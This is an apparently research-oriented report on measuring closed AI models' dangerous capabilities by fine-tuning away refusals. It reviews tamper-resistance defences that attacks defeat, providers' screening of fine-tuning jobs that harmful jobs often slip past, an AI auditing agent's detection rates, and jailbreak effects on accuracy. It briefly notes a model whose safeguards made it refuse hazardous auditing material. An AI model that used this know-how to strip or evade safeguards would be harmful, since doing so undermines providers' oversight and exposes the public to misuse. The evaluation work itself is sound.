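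A small fine-tuning job that removes a filtered model's refusals would leave it willing to answer but mostly unable to answer correctly. The low score would be accurate, and it would show that the earlier refusals had not been hiding much. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

A model with a low score could still be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, and a search tool could put it there. Someone with the right data can also restore missing knowledge by fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research on Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training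 data. Fine-tuning on some of those genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities.

All of these filtering experiments used models far smaller than today's leading closed models. Rathi and Radford note that most leading developers do at least basic filtering, but an outside tester usually can't tell how much a particular developer removed or how well the filter worked.

### Can developers make refusals resist fine-tuning?

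Many researchers have tried to make refusals survive fine-tuning, mostly to protect open-weight models. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

They tampered with each model in nine ways. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal activity while it answered. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 sets of training settings. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which gives scores from 0 to 1, and ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They reported the most harmful result for which the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. Without that limit, some tampered models scored high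 for harmfulness after losing most of their ability.

Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one method. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a more limited test of larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under a method that raised the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83, so size offered no protection.

The defended models did little better. The most successful defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training so that the model learns to withstand them. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the original. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and a much smaller amount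 of harmful data. After the researchers adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under that attack. Under the strong version, every score stayed at 0.82 or above.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says that dozens of fine-tuning steps have consistently been enough to undo the best methods, including those designed to resist tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks defeat both TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

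These results may make closed models look easier to tamper with than they are. The researchers had full control of the weights and 40 attempts per method, while an outside tester pays for each job and can change only a few settings. The provider also runs the training, so it can use defences that are useless for open-weight models. Qi and colleagues suggest that providers could protect the first few tokens in customers' fine-tuning jobs, as in their experiment. In most of their tests, this protection made little difference to how well models learned ordinary tasks, although Llama-2's accuracy after training on school mathematics was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it.

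A defence that kept fine-tuning from undoing safety training would stop outside testers as well as malicious customers, because both need the model to stop refusing. The tester would pay for a fine-tuning job, get back a model that still refused, and be unable to measure what it could do. A defence that made harmful fine-tuning damage the model could be more misleading, since the tuned model might answer every question badly and seem never to have been dangerous.

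## How do developers screen fine-tuning jobs, and how well does it work?

Providers can check a fine-tuning job at several points, from when a customer requests access until long after the tuned model is in use. But researchers have repeatedly got harmful jobs through commercial screening, as Murphy and colleagues did at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An experimental detector from 2025 caught 56.2% of harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones, so if harmful jobs are rare, nearly all the jobs it flagged would be harmless.

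A single check is unlikely to be enough. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after tuning. In its experiments, a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks at another, and its success also depended on the model.

### Who may open a job

Some checks apply to the customer. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for identity verification, business verification or both before it opens certain features. A business can expect to be asked for its legal name, address and tax number. For reinforcement fine-tuning, someone on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face. In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* (RL is reinforcement learning), a safety researcher reports doing this and passing immediately.

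When Anthropic and Amazon first offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku in July 2024, customers had to request access from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. According to Anthropic, the service became generally available on 1 November that year. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers because it is winding down the service.

An identity check can stop people the provider has already banned, and may discourage those who don't want their name attached to a harmful model. The provider learns nothing from it about what the customer plans to train. Honest customers mostly lose some time and privacy, though a small research group without a registered business could struggle if the provider requires one.

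### Checks on the training data

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it screened customers' training data with its Moderation API (a classifier for harmful text) and a second system powered by GPT-4, according to its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. For reinforcement fine-tuning jobs, OpenAI also screens the customer's test file. Screening takes longer for larger files, and a training file can hold up to 50,000 examples, but once a file has passed, customers can reuse it in later jobs without waiting again.

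Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure, and runs its own checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page from July 2025 covering GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, describes a filter that checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. If the filter finds anything above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

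A filter like this can catch a file full of openly harmful answers, but it can't predict what the model will do after training, and even ordinary data sometimes weakens refusals. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's current moderation classifier over the data from eight harmful fine-tuning jobs, and it flagged nothing in most of them. The same classifier flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset from Nvidia, including a passage about why people fear death.

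Customers complain about such false alarms. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (RAI is short for "responsible AI"), Cohen (2024) reports that Azure rejected a GPT-4o job for violence, although OpenAI's public moderation tool had passed the data. A customer in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* got an "unsafe training file" message from OpenAI when trying to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The same file had caused no trouble with GPT-3.5, and the public tool flagged none of it even at a very strict setting. These complaints suggest that providers use different or stricter filters than the ones they publish, so a customer can't reliably test a file in advance. However, nobody outside these companies can check whether the data was as clean as the customers thought, and forum complaints don't show how common the problem is.

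Some legitimate customers need training data that does contain the kind of content the filter is meant to detect. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes an organisation that needed examples of violent text to train a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its finished models, but that approval didn't cover the check on training data, and the job failed.

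### Safety data mixed into training

Because the provider runs the training, it can add examples of refusals to the customer's file. Egler and colleagues list this among the defences that alter the training, along with removing problematic examples and steering the model's internal activity away from undesirable concepts.

Safety data seems best suited to accidents, like the one Guo and colleagues reversed with a few safety examples. It is less likely to work against a customer who wants to remove the model's refusals, because the customer's examples train the model to do the opposite. Safety data could also make an honest customer's model refuse too much. For instance, if a hospital tunes a model on frank medical questions, the provider's examples might make the model more reluctant to answer them.

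Anthropic may have used something similar. It said in July 2024 that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but didn't explain how. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* describes the whole process for customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The customer uploads between 32 and 10,000 examples, AWS trains a private copy of the model, and the customer buys computing capacity to run it. The walkthrough includes no content check, although AWS could have run one without mentioning it.

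### Tests of the tuned model

After training, the provider tests the tuned model. When a model fails the 13-category safety test, OpenAI tells the customer which categories caused the failure. If a customer pauses a reinforcement job to try out the partly trained model, OpenAI screens that version too. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and checks it for the same four kinds of content it looks for in the training data. If the model fails, Microsoft does not charge for the training.

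Google's published guidance describes an evaluation that Google Cloud can run automatically when a tuning job finishes. It is optional and the customer configures it, so it can't stop a customer who wants a harmful model.

Testing the fine-tuned model has a clear advantage over reading the training file, because it measures what the training did. It should catch the simplest case, a model that now answers ordinary harmful requests, whether or not the customer intended that. But it can miss models that behave badly only in some circumstances. Several of the harmful models that Egler and colleagues studied looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful questions, and only closer testing revealed that they were severely misaligned.

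When the test goes wrong, customers see a job that trains successfully and then fails. In a log posted in the thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, OpenAI's service trained a GPT-4.1 mini model for about 47 minutes and then began evaluating it against the usage policies. The evaluation hit an internal error, and two retries didn't help. The job failed more than 40 minutes after the model was ready, without any finding that the model was harmful. Several customers described similar errors in October 2025, in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, including one whose data was unrelated to the categories in the error messages.

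Screening results can also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated a job that had passed earlier, using the same data and settings, and the model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, another customer complained that OpenAI had wrongly flagged an expensive job. The customer later wrote that, according to the support system, there had been no charge because the job had failed.

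Even when everything works, the checks take time. In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a safety researcher reports that the smallest reinforcement job they could run took two hours, and estimates that it would have taken about 20 minutes without the overhead. That overhead included validating the data, starting up and checking the finished model against OpenAI's policies.

### Filters and account review during use

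Once the customer starts using the tuned model, the provider can still screen every request and answer. Google Cloud's *Safety overview* recommends content filters and describes Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses. Such a filter can block a harmful answer even if every earlier check has failed, but it can also block harmless ones. For example, a company that tunes a model to summarise crime reports might need special permission to loosen the filter.

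A provider can also look at an account's behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) says the company continuously runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse. AWS keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, also for up to 30 days. These rules differ by model, so they may not apply to a customer's tuned copy of an older model.

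Account review can reveal patterns that no single request would, such as hundreds of questions about the same pathogen. But the model may have already answered some of them by the time the pattern is clear. The main drawback for honest customers is reduced confidentiality. A law firm or hospital may not want anyone to store its prompts for a month.

### An AI model as the auditor

Most of these checks look at one thing in isolation, either the training file or the model's answers. Egler and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do better by looking at everything together. Their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training file, the original model and the tuned model. It could:

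- read examples from the file one at a time, or get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers
- write and run Python code
- run the 330 harmful questions from Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment, either unchanged or adapted to what it had found in the training data

When the agent had enough evidence, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would choose a threshold and block the jobs that scored at or above it. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4, couldn't serve as the agent because its safeguards made it refuse to engage with some of the hazardous material.

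The researchers fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight of the jobs were harmful and reproduced from earlier research, and all eight got past OpenAI's existing checks. The five benign jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer, a set of questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every job 20 times, giving 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of benign ones.

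| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs caught with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful questions only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus adapted questions | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
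| The same, plus Python (all tools) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard questions alone, the closest thing here to a provider's routine test of a tuned model, caught fewer than a fifth of the harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Questions adapted to the training file improved detection a lot. With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight harmful jobs in at least some of its audits and could often explain what was wrong with the model.

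The 56.2% figure is shaky, though, because a 1% false-alarm rate on 100 benign audits means one false alarm, and those audits covered only five datasets. In the table, adding a summary of the file cut detection at the 1% rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. One or two benign audits with very high scores probably forced the threshold up, since the summary and Python are unlikely to have had such large effects themselves. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent detected between 57% and 61% with each of the same three sets of tools, so a bit over half is probably a fair estimate of its detection rate with those tools.

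Some of the false alarms were also arguably correct. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent, and the teaching code could help someone find ways to attack software. More oddly, the agent gave the protein dataset high risk scores because it judged that the data taught false medical information. The experiment counts blocking an honest customer whose job accidentally weakened the model's refusals as a mistake, but a provider would have to decide whether to block that customer.

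Repeating the audit reduced the false alarms. When an extra auditor read the reports from ten separate audits and then investigated further, it caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same two tools. A single audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1. The average tuning job in the study cost $120, so ten audits would still be affordable, at least for jobs of that size.

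Egler and colleagues say that their detector outperforms others, but concede that attackers could still often evade it and that it needs more work before a provider could rely on it. The same design would probably do better with today's models, which are much stronger than Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. But people trying to hide a harmful job also have better models to help them.

### Why most flagged jobs would be innocent

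When harmful fine-tuning jobs are rare, even a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can flag more harmless jobs than harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 100,000 jobs and one in 1,000 is harmful. There are then 100 harmful jobs and 99,900 harmless ones. The detector would flag 999 of the harmless jobs, so even if it also caught all 100 harmful ones, only about 9% of the 1,099 flagged jobs would be harmful.

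With the 56.2% detection rate, the result is worse. The provider flags about 1,055 jobs, of which 56 are harmful, so roughly 19 out of 20 alarms are false, and 44 harmful jobs get through. In general:

share of flagged jobs that are harmful = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of all jobs that are harmful. If one job in 100 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, about 36% of the flagged jobs would be harmful. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, a detector that caught every harmful job would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct, and one that caught 56.2% would need a rate of about 0.06%. An experiment with 100 benign audits is too small to measure false-alarm rates that low.

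The detector would still have cut the number of jobs needing a closer look from 100,000 to about 1,055, which a team of people could review. At $1 per audit, checking all 100,000 jobs would cost $100,000, or about $1,800 for each harmful job caught, not counting the reviewers' pay. But if the provider automatically blocked every flagged job, it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each harmful one it stopped. A second automatic check would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, and an unusual but innocent dataset, such as the Kashmiri one, might well trigger both.

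Providers have a commercial reason to set lenient screening thresholds. A customer whose job is wrongly rejected may switch to another provider, while a provider may never learn of a harmful job that it missed.

### Better screening leaves outsiders with less to measure

The false-alarm rate hardly matters to an honest outside tester, because an alarm about their job would be correct. The tester wants a model that answers harmful requests, and screening exists to stop customers from getting one. Screening can detect what a job does to a model but not why the customer wants it, so a perfect system would also prevent honest testers from making their measurements.

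Imperfect screening can make a score too low without the tester knowing why, because safety data mixed into the training may leave some refusals in place and an output filter may hold back some answers. An outright rejection is easier to handle because the tester knows that there is no measurement. A failed safety test can even be slightly informative. If OpenAI reports that a tuned model failed the category for illicit advice, the model gave too many answers that it should have refused, though this doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

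Screening also limits which models outsiders can measure, so they will mostly get results for models whose providers screen badly. Good screening improves safety by giving malicious customers less opportunity for misuse, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about what the model could do without refusals. Knowing this still matters, because somebody could steal the weights or find a jailbreak that works without fine-tuning.

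A tester who gets a fine-tuning job past the screening has to decide how much to publish. Full details would let other researchers repeat the measurement, but they would also help people who want to misuse the model. The provider would presumably also block the method, and then nobody could check the result. Without the details, readers have to trust the tester. Trying to get past the screening may also break the provider's terms of use.

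Providers could solve much of this by exempting testers they trust. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* warns that the default moderation could get in the way of some safety research, and suggests OpenAI might agree to remove it. Ayala's experience on Azure shows that an exemption has to cover every check that could stop the job, including the one on training data. But researchers with an exemption rely on the provider's permission, not just the access any paying customer has, and the provider could refuse the next researcher who asks.

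## Does a model keep its abilities when its refusals are trained away?

A model usually keeps its factual knowledge when fine-tuning removes its refusals, but it can lose some of its ability to write good answers or reason before answering. In most tests so far, multiple-choice scores changed by only a few percentage points. Those scores can stay steady while other abilities get worse, so a tester needs more than one kind of result.

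### Refusals, answer quality and accuracy

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) separately measured three things that are easy to confuse: how often a model refuses, how detailed and well written its answers are, and how often they are right. It tested open-weight models before and after removing their refusals. The refusal test used open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. The accuracy test used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about related knowledge that is harmless in itself. To measure quality, another model rated the answers to 100 trivia questions.

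Researchers tested five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, while versions modified to remove refusals answered up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP stayed at about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. But fine-tuning typically lowered the quality ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. When the researchers removed refusals by editing the weights directly, quality stayed about the same, so the damage seems to come from fine-tuning rather than the loss of refusals. This doesn't help outside testers much, because they can fine-tune a closed model but can't edit its weights directly.

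Dombrowski and colleagues also multiply accuracy by the share of dangerous questions answered, to estimate how much help a model would give in practice. A model with 80% accuracy that answers 5% of dangerous questions scores 4%, and one that answers 95% scores 76%. The gap between the scores shows how much help the refusals were preventing. The calculation assumes that the model knows as much about the dangerous questions as about the harmless ones, and the researchers concede that the score may be too high if the model knows less. A tester measuring ability should report accuracy and the share of questions answered separately.

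Models also seldom refuse multiple-choice questions. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight models each WMDP question both with four options and as an open question. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each open question ten times. Even when it refused most of those times, it almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and it picked the right letter about as often as on questions it had never refused. This is direct evidence that refusals were hiding knowledge, at least in models of this size.

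This seems to happen because the model selects a letter before a refusal can form. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply in the middle layers, while the refusal signal stayed near zero. When the researchers switched off ten components that promote letter answers, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%.

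An outside tester might therefore be able to measure a closed model's factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions and no fine-tuning, but this doesn't always work. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the 1,273 multiple-choice questions of MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams, and the model refused 222 of them. It scored 79.7% counting refusals as wrong, and 96.6% on the questions it answered. If it had also got every refused question right, it would have scored 97.2%.

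The true figure is probably near the top of that range. Three other models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused, so most of those questions weren't especially hard. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions, so its true score could be anywhere from under 1% to over 99%. Okonkwo and colleagues found that the refused RareBench questions came back with no text, which suggests that a filter blocked them before the model answered, and fine-tuning wouldn't remove such a filter.

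### Test scores before and after tuning

The clearest before-and-after comparison on a closed model dates from 2023. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, as part of a safety-testing project with the company. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of safety training.) After training on 340 examples, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. The researchers also ran five ordinary benchmarks:

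| Benchmark | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.0% | 81.3% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| AGIEval (exams written for people) | 53.3% | 51.4% | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37% | 35% | 2% | 3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 85.1% | 82.1% | 54.9% | 55.2% |
| TruthfulQA (informative answers) | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 99.8% |

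GPT-4 lost between 0.7 and 3 points on the first four tests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores hardly changed. The TruthfulQA scores rose, but they measure only whether an answer gave any information, not whether it was true. A model that has stopped declining questions should score higher on that measure even if its abilities have not improved.

The mathematics scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored 37%, far below the 82.1% that *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports on GSM8K questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. GPT-4 probably had to answer without working through the problem first. If so, the test couldn't have detected damage to its reasoning.

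Zhan and colleagues also tried 16 more complex requests. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten directly and refused the other six until prompted further. A small fine-tuning job may therefore leave some refusals in place on complex requests, the kind testers care about most.

Both models tested are several generations old, and unlike most leading models now, neither was trained to reason at length before answering. The results show that a closed model could lose most of its refusals and keep its general knowledge, but they don't show how much a model from late 2026 would lose.

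Later work has looked at abilities that multiple-choice tests don't cover. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of persuasion, reports that a model tuned to remove refusals refused little and was about as persuasive as the original, with answers of similar quality. The researchers had worried that the tuning would change the model's style so much that it became less persuasive.

Two measurements from 2026, both on open-weight models, suggest that how much ability a model loses depends on how it was changed. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* removed the direction for refusal from six models with 8 to 32 billion weights, without fine-tuning them. Scores on 1,000 MMLU questions changed by 2.1 percentage points in one model and by less than one point in the other five.

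By contrast, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that published third-party fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen models scored, on average, over nine points lower on general capability than the models they came from. The Qwen fine-tunes also did about 20 points worse on a measure of excessive refusal, so fine-tuning can make a model refuse more harmless requests. The training that removes refusals can greatly reduce a model's knowledge, even though removing them apparently has little effect on it in itself.

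### Using prompts instead

A tester could instead use jailbreak prompts, which don't change the model's weights. But the model then has to process the jailbreak along with the question, which may make its answer worse.

To measure that loss, researchers need to know how well the model would have done without refusals. Nikolić and colleagues solved this by making Llama models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, either through instructions or through training. They then tried eight ways of getting past the refusals and compared the answers with those of the original models. They call the loss the "jailbreak tax":

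tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after a jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answers. If a model got 90% right originally and 60% after a jailbreak, the tax would be one third. The tax reached 92% for one method on mathematics and was close to zero for others. Methods that got past refusals equally often could differ greatly in accuracy, so a high rate of compliance did not mean that the answers were accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model that refused because of its own safety training, also lost accuracy, with a tax of up to 26%.

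Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy in the same experiments, which seems encouraging for outside testers, although the test was easy. The researchers trained the models on correct answers in the subject they had been refusing, which may have taught them some of what the test measured. The refusals were also artificial, since the researchers had just added them.

Jailbreak prompts now weaken strong models much less than they used to. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original score, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. The strongest jailbreak lowered Opus's score by only about 2%.

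Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models when they compared three sizes of Llama. The results may differ because most of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study used ciphers, which stronger models are better at reading. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score. Using only one would have made the losses look larger.

For factual knowledge, prompting is therefore a serious alternative to fine-tuning, but it does worse when the questions require reasoning. Averaged over all the models, performance fell by 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In a preliminary experiment with Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the questions can stay in plain language, but it can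 damage reasoning in a different way.

### When tuning removes the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which accounts for much of their strength on hard problems. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain only questions and final answers trains them to skip the working.

Supervised tuning for Gemini has this effect, so Google Cloud advises customers to run tuned models with little or no thinking. That is enough for sorting customer emails, but a tester's questions may need several pages of reasoning.

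Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained adapters for four small open-weight reasoning models on chemistry questions with explained answers but no separate reasoning. They then measured how often each model still produced complete reasoning before answering. On new chemistry questions, the rate fell to zero in two of the models while their accuracy kept rising, to between 50% and 57%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the loss.

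The models were trained on chemistry, though, so their rising scores may just show that they had learned some of it. The results on school mathematics are more useful. After Qwen3-8B was tuned on chemistry in its default format, it produced complete reasoning on only 60% of the mathematics problems. It got 98% of those and 80% of all the problems right, which implies that it got about 53% of the rest right. Some of this gap may exist because the model failed to finish its reasoning on the harder problems, but it probably also got many problems wrong because it skipped the reasoning.

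The effect varied between models. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B kept its reasoning on nearly all the mathematics problems. A Llama model kept it on 58% or 100% of them, depending on how the training file marked the missing reasoning. Twist and colleagues prevented much of the loss by changing which parts of each example counted in training, but fine-tuning API customers generally can't do this.

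Turning thinking back on after fine-tuning may not help. *GRADE* (2026) reports that one score for grading the work of AI tutors fell from 0.72 to 0.22 when researchers turned on thinking in a model with a trained adapter. The model's reasoning was empty, although it had plenty of room to reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained only on final decisions, where prompts meant to restore its reasoning made its decisions worse.

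The size of the resulting error depends on the test. Zhu and colleagues compared Claude models' scores on unmodified questions with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning added an average of 1 percentage point on the biology part of WMDP, 7 points on a test of laboratory protocols, 17 on planning DNA cloning and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Testing a tuned model that no longer reasons might therefore measure factual knowledge almost correctly but greatly underestimate the ability to solve hard scientific problems.

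Fine-tuning may lower the score of a model that relies on long reasoning by stopping it from reasoning, even if its other abilities are intact. Suppose the original could solve 80% of a set of problems with long reasoning and 55% without it. A tuned version that answers directly and scores 55% has lost only the habit of reasoning, but it looks like a much weaker model. The tester can roughly estimate the loss by running the original on difficult harmless questions with reasoning on and off. Adding that difference to the tuned model's score on dangerous questions could be misleading, because the two sets of questions may need different amounts of reasoning. It's safer to report the result as the model's ability without long reasoning.

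### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a closed model 200 difficult questions. Before fine-tuning, the model refuses 80 and gets 72 of the other 120 right, so its raw score is 36%. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 36% to 76% (152 out of 200).

After fine-tuning, the model refuses 4 questions and gets 108 right, or 54%. The usual 95% margin for sampling error, where p is the score and n the number of questions, is:

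margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 0.07

If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the tuned model would probably score between 47% and 61% on the whole pool.

That range describes the tuned model, but the tester wants to know about the original. If the training taught the model nothing relevant, the original already had the knowledge behind the tuned model's correct answers. The tuned model's score of 54% is then evidence that the original could score at least about 54% without its refusals, or at least 47% after allowing for sampling error.

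The original model may be more capable than the tuned model's score suggests, because most of what can go wrong makes the score too low. The tuned model still refuses four questions, may have lost some knowledge or stopped reasoning, and might do better with a different prompt. The original could even score above 76%, since with more time to reason it might also correct some of the 48 wrong answers.

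The lower bound fails if the training taught the model some of the answers. Suppose the training file covered the same subject as the test, and the model learned 30 of its 108 correct answers from it. Without that training it would have got 78 right, or 39%, so the tester's estimate for the original model would be 15 points too high. The 54% would still fairly describe the tuned model, which might interest someone who wants to know what a customer could build.

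Guessing can also raise the score. If each question has four options, a model that stops refusing and picks letters at random will get about a quarter of the new questions right. If the four questions the tuned model still refuses are among the 80 it originally refused, it answers 76 new questions. Guessing would get about 19 of them right and raise the score from 36% to 45.5% without any knowledge. If the tuned model still gets the original 72 right, its score of 54% means it gets 36 of the new ones right, nearly twice what guessing would produce. This suggests that the model knew some of the answers it had refused to give, but fewer than the rise from 36% to 54% implies.

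### Controls

The tester can check whether tuning damaged the model by comparing the original and tuned models on the 120 of 200 test questions that the original answered. If the original got 72 of them right and the tuned model gets only 60, the tuning has probably done damage, and the tuned model's overall score is likely to understate what the original can do.

A careful tester would also run benchmarks of harmless tasks before and after tuning, with the same prompts and settings. These would include difficult reasoning problems and questions that need long answers, because both abilities can decline while multiple-choice scores stay the same. A drop on a broad multiple-choice test such as MMLU-Pro is still a useful warning. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions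 each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

The benchmarks have to be large enough to detect a realistic loss. With 200 questions and a score near 54%, the margin of error is 7 points, so a 3-point drop could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 questions and a score of 75%, the margin is just under 3 points. The tester should also read some of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2, an old language model, to measure how unpredictable the text was, and identified models that were answering incoherently by their very unpredictable text.

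Harmless benchmarks are an imperfect control, because a tuned model might do well on them but badly on questions it used to refuse. Nikolić and colleagues found a way to test this. They reworded ordinary mathematics problems to mention crimes or weapons, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them, and wrote matching versions about unicorns and magic potions. Both versions used the same mathematics, and the answers were easy to check. A tester could give both to a tuned model and see whether it does worse on the ones the original model refused.

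The training data should be unrelated to the test. If the test is about virology, the training examples shouldn't contain any biology, and the tester should check the file for overlap with the test questions. It also helps to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same amount of ordinary data. If both copies lose five points on the harmless benchmarks, the loss probably comes from fine-tuning in general and not from removing refusals. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* used a similar control, removing a random direction from each model and comparing the effect with that of removing the refusal direction.

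Finally, the tester should repeat the tuning job, because two runs of the same procedure can produce noticeably different models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested how well editing the weights of older and newer open-weight models removed their refusals. The share of harmful requests that a model still refused varied from run to run. Once Young allowed for this variation, only one of ten comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a clear difference. Results from fine-tuning a closed model might vary more or less than these did, and a tester can't measure that variation with a single job.

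If the tester runs five jobs and reports only the best score, part of that score will be luck. They can avoid this by choosing the best model on one set of questions and measuring it on another. Reporting all five results would also show readers how much the score varies between runs.

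## Can fine-tuning bring out abilities that prompting misses?

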